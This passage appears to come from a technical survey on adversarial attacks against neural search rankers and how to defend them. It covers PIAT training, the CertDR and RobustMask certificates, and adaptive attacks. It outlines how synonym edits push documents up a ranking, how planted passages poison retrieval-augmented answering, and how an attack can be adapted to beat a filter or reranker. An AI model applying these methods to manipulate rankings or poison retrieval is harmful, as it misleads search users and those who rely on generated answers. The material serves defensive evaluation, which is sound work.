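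The bound justifies the training goal, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained ranker is robust, because it covers the worst of all allowed edits, while training uses only the edits that an attack finds. Splitting the error into two kinds also doesn't prove that robustness must reduce effectiveness, since a perfect ranker would have zero error of both kinds. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does in practice.

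The training loss gives equal weight to ranking clean passages well and to keeping their order the same after an attack:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Liu and colleagues attacked ten candidate passages for each of 100,000 training queries, replacing at most 20 words per passage. To test the result, they attacked nine passages, spread over the same ranks as in PRADA's tests, for each of 1,000 other queries. The table shows the results for a BERT cross-encoder. PIAT has three versions, which differ in how they compare the two orders, and the table shows the one that resisted attacks best.

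| Defence | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms in training | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the clean score by 0.009, while PIAT raises it by 0.006, though that gain is not marked as significant. However, Liu and colleagues report that a very low λ noticeably hurts clean effectiveness while adding little robustness.

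The attack results are harder to interpret because the training and test edits came from the same method. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether they attacked each defended ranker afresh or reused edits made for the undefended one. When they attacked BM25 with edits designed for BERT, 56.4% of the passages rose in rank. BM25 had no defence, yet it did almost as well as BERT after ordinary adversarial training. If they also reused edits on the defended rankers, part of PIAT's advantage could come from the edits having been designed for a different ranker.

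### Certificates for the top of a ranking

A certified defence is meant to rule out a successful attack by any allowed edit, including edits no attacker has tried. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the first such defence for neural rankers, CertDR, in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. For a given query, CertDR certifies that no document ranked below the top K can enter it through synonym replacements.

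CertDR relies on randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of a document and replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a set of similar words, which includes the word itself. The ranker scores every copy, and the average becomes the document's score:

$$\bar f(q,d) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \Pi_d}\left[f(q,R)\right]$$

Here Π_d is the distribution of random copies of d. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", their sets of similar words probably overlap. Many random copies of the edited document could therefore also have come from the original, which limits how far the average can move.

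For each word w, let o_w be the smallest overlap between its set and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. If the attacker may replace E words and the ranker's scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible score after an attack is

$$\max_{d'}\bar f(q,d') \le \min\left(\bar f(q,d)+o_d,\;1\right), \qquad o_d = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{E} o_{w_j}$$

The product covers the E words with the smallest overlaps. CertDR then certifies a list if

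$$\bar f(q,d_K)-\bar f(q,d_{K+1}) > \max_{d \text{ below } K} o_d$$

The score gap between places K and K + 1 must be larger than the most an attacker could add to the score of any document below place K.

Suppose K is 10, the tenth document scores 0.80 and the eleventh scores 0.55, a gap of 0.25. If every word has an overlap of 0.9, the maximum gain from three replacements is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, which exceeds the gap, so the list fails. With ten replacements, the maximum is 0.65. Wu and colleagues allow the attacker to replace every word that has a synonym, so a list can pass only if its documents have few such words or the sets overlap almost completely.

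As a result, few queries get a certificate. The table shows the share of 200 queries that CertDR certified with a BERT ranker.

| K | MS MARCO passages | MS MARCO documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0% |

A query without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the bound assumes the worst about the ranker. The certificates are also statistical. Wu and colleagues estimated the scores from 1,000 random copies and accepted a list when at least 95% confident.

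A valid certificate would hold against an attacker who knows everything about CertDR, as long as the attacker uses only synonyms from the list. It doesn't cover inserted sentences, hidden instructions, words outside the list, changes to the query or planted documents. It also allows documents within the top K to change places, so someone could edit an irrelevant document at rank 10 to move it to first place. A certified top ten can also be full of irrelevant documents.

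The guarantee applies only to the smoothed ranker, which is less effective than the original. On MS MARCO documents, smoothing lowered MRR@10 from 0.443 to 0.364, even after Wu and colleagues had trained the ranker on randomly altered text. Without that training, it was 0.226. Smoothing also takes more computation. Ranking 100 candidates with 1,000 copies of each candidate would take 100,000 runs of the network instead of 100.

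Wu and colleagues also used PRADA to attack both CertDR and a ranker trained on random synonyms. On documents, the attack raised 40.0% of its targets against CertDR and 57.0% against the other ranker. However, the 57.0% covers all 200 queries, while the 40.0% covers only those with a certificate. With K = 10, the setting they used for documents, 3.0% of queries had a certificate, so the 40.0% appears to come from six queries. A fair comparison would use the same queries for both defences.

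PRADA's 40.0% success rate is consistent with the certificates because it counts any rise, including one from rank 80 to rank 40, while the certificates only guarantee that documents outside the top ten stay out.

### A guarantee that needs checking

In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that a defender can't know an attacker's synonym list in advance. Their defence hides random words instead of replacing them, then averages the scores. If few words remain visible, the attacker's words will often be hidden. They report top-ten certificates for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, and a loss of 1% to 2% in clean effectiveness. They also claim to certify over 20% of top-ten candidates against any changes affecting up to 30% of the text.

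The proof does not support these certificates as printed. For a text of T words with k left visible and R edited, it limits the rise in score to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{T}{k}}\cdot\beta\cdot\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

where β is an average score between 0 and 1 and Δ is the chance that at least one edited word stays visible. Take a ten-word text with five words visible. Suppose one edited word raises the score from 0 to 1 whenever it is visible. It is visible half the time, so the average score rises by 0.5. The formula allows a rise of at most 0.5 ÷ 252, or 0.002.

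The error comes from the first factor, which counts the probability of each choice of visible words a second time. Without that factor, and with β set to its maximum of 1, the bound is simply Δ. But Δ is large when many words are edited. In a 58-word passage with 17 edited words and six visible words, it is 0.89, so a certificate would need a score gap of at least 0.89. Liu and colleagues also estimate β from random samples, although an attacker would choose the worst words. Their defence may still work well in practice. They report that it cuts PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%, but this is a test against a known attack and does not guarantee protection against others.

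A proof can also cover a part of the system other than the ranker. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) claims provable guarantees for answers based on web search. It protects these answers by selecting a subset of the retrieved documents. Such a guarantee would not stop a page from rising in the search results.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Researchers usually test a defence against attacks that existed before it, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt the attack to it. Research on image and text classifiers repeatedly ran into this problem. Both certified-defence papers describe an arms race in which defences work against known attacks and then fail against new ones. Liu and colleagues note that defences against character changes typically don't work against word replacements, and vice versa.

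Adapting an attack to a defence can be simple. If the defence is a filter for unnatural text, the attacker includes the filter's score when choosing edits. If the defence is random, as in smoothing, an attack that tests one word at a time may fail because its feedback is noisy. The attacker can then average several runs before deciding whether to keep a word. A low success rate for the original attack doesn't show how well the adapted attack would do or how much more effort it would take.

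*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests a defence against an attack adapted to it. The attack plants passages in the collection of a question-answering system, and the defence is a cross-encoder that reranks the retrieved passages. The adapted attack includes the cross-encoder's scores in its search for effective text.

| Defence and attack | Planted passage in top ten | Time for the attack |
|---|---|---|
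| No defence | 84.6% | 15 minutes |
| Reranker, original attack | 73.2% | 15 minutes |
| Reranker, adapted attack | 79.4% | 42 minutes |

The reranker seems to lower the original attack's success rate by 11.4 percentage points, but it lowers the adapted attack's by only 5.2, so more than half of the apparent protection disappears. Adapting the attack makes it slower and its text slightly less fluent, which may matter if the attacker wants to plant thousands of passages. The attacker also optimised against the same reranker that served as the defence, and might do worse against an unknown one.

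Other defences also need to be tested against attacks adapted to them. *GRADA* (2025) introduces a reranker that uses the similarity between retrieved documents to rank planted ones lower. It reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG, an existing attack, from 55.7% to 26.1% in one setting and from 46.5% to 29.0% in another. Ordinary rerankers barely helped, because the planted text was highly relevant to the question. An obvious adapted attack on GRADA would make the planted document resemble the genuine ones.

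### Checks for a robustness claim, applied to PIAT

PIAT's results support the claim that it made BERT-style rerankers less vulnerable to the synonym attack used in training, with no visible drop in performance on clean text. The checks below show why the claim can't be much broader.

1. Find out which changes the test allowed. In PIAT's test, the attacker could replace up to 20 words in MS MARCO passages, which average 58 words. Inserted sentences, altered queries and planted passages were not part of it.
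2. Compare the clean and attacked scores with those of the same ranker without the defence. BERT with PIAT is better on both, so its robustness isn't a side effect of poor ranking.
3. Check whether the test changes came from the method used in training. They did, and Liu and colleagues themselves list unseen attacks as future work.
4. Look for an attack made afresh against the defended ranker by someone who knows how the defence works. The paper describes none, so the 36.1% success rate may be too low.
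5. Make sure that every defence faces the same measure. PIAT's rate covers all the attacked queries, but the rate that the paper gives for CertDR (56.9%) covers only certified ones. The two shouldn't be compared.
6. Test changes that ought to alter the ranking. PIAT penalises any change in order after an edit, so it could also teach a ranker to ignore an edit that matters. Running the trained ranker on the negation pairs in NevIR would show whether it does.
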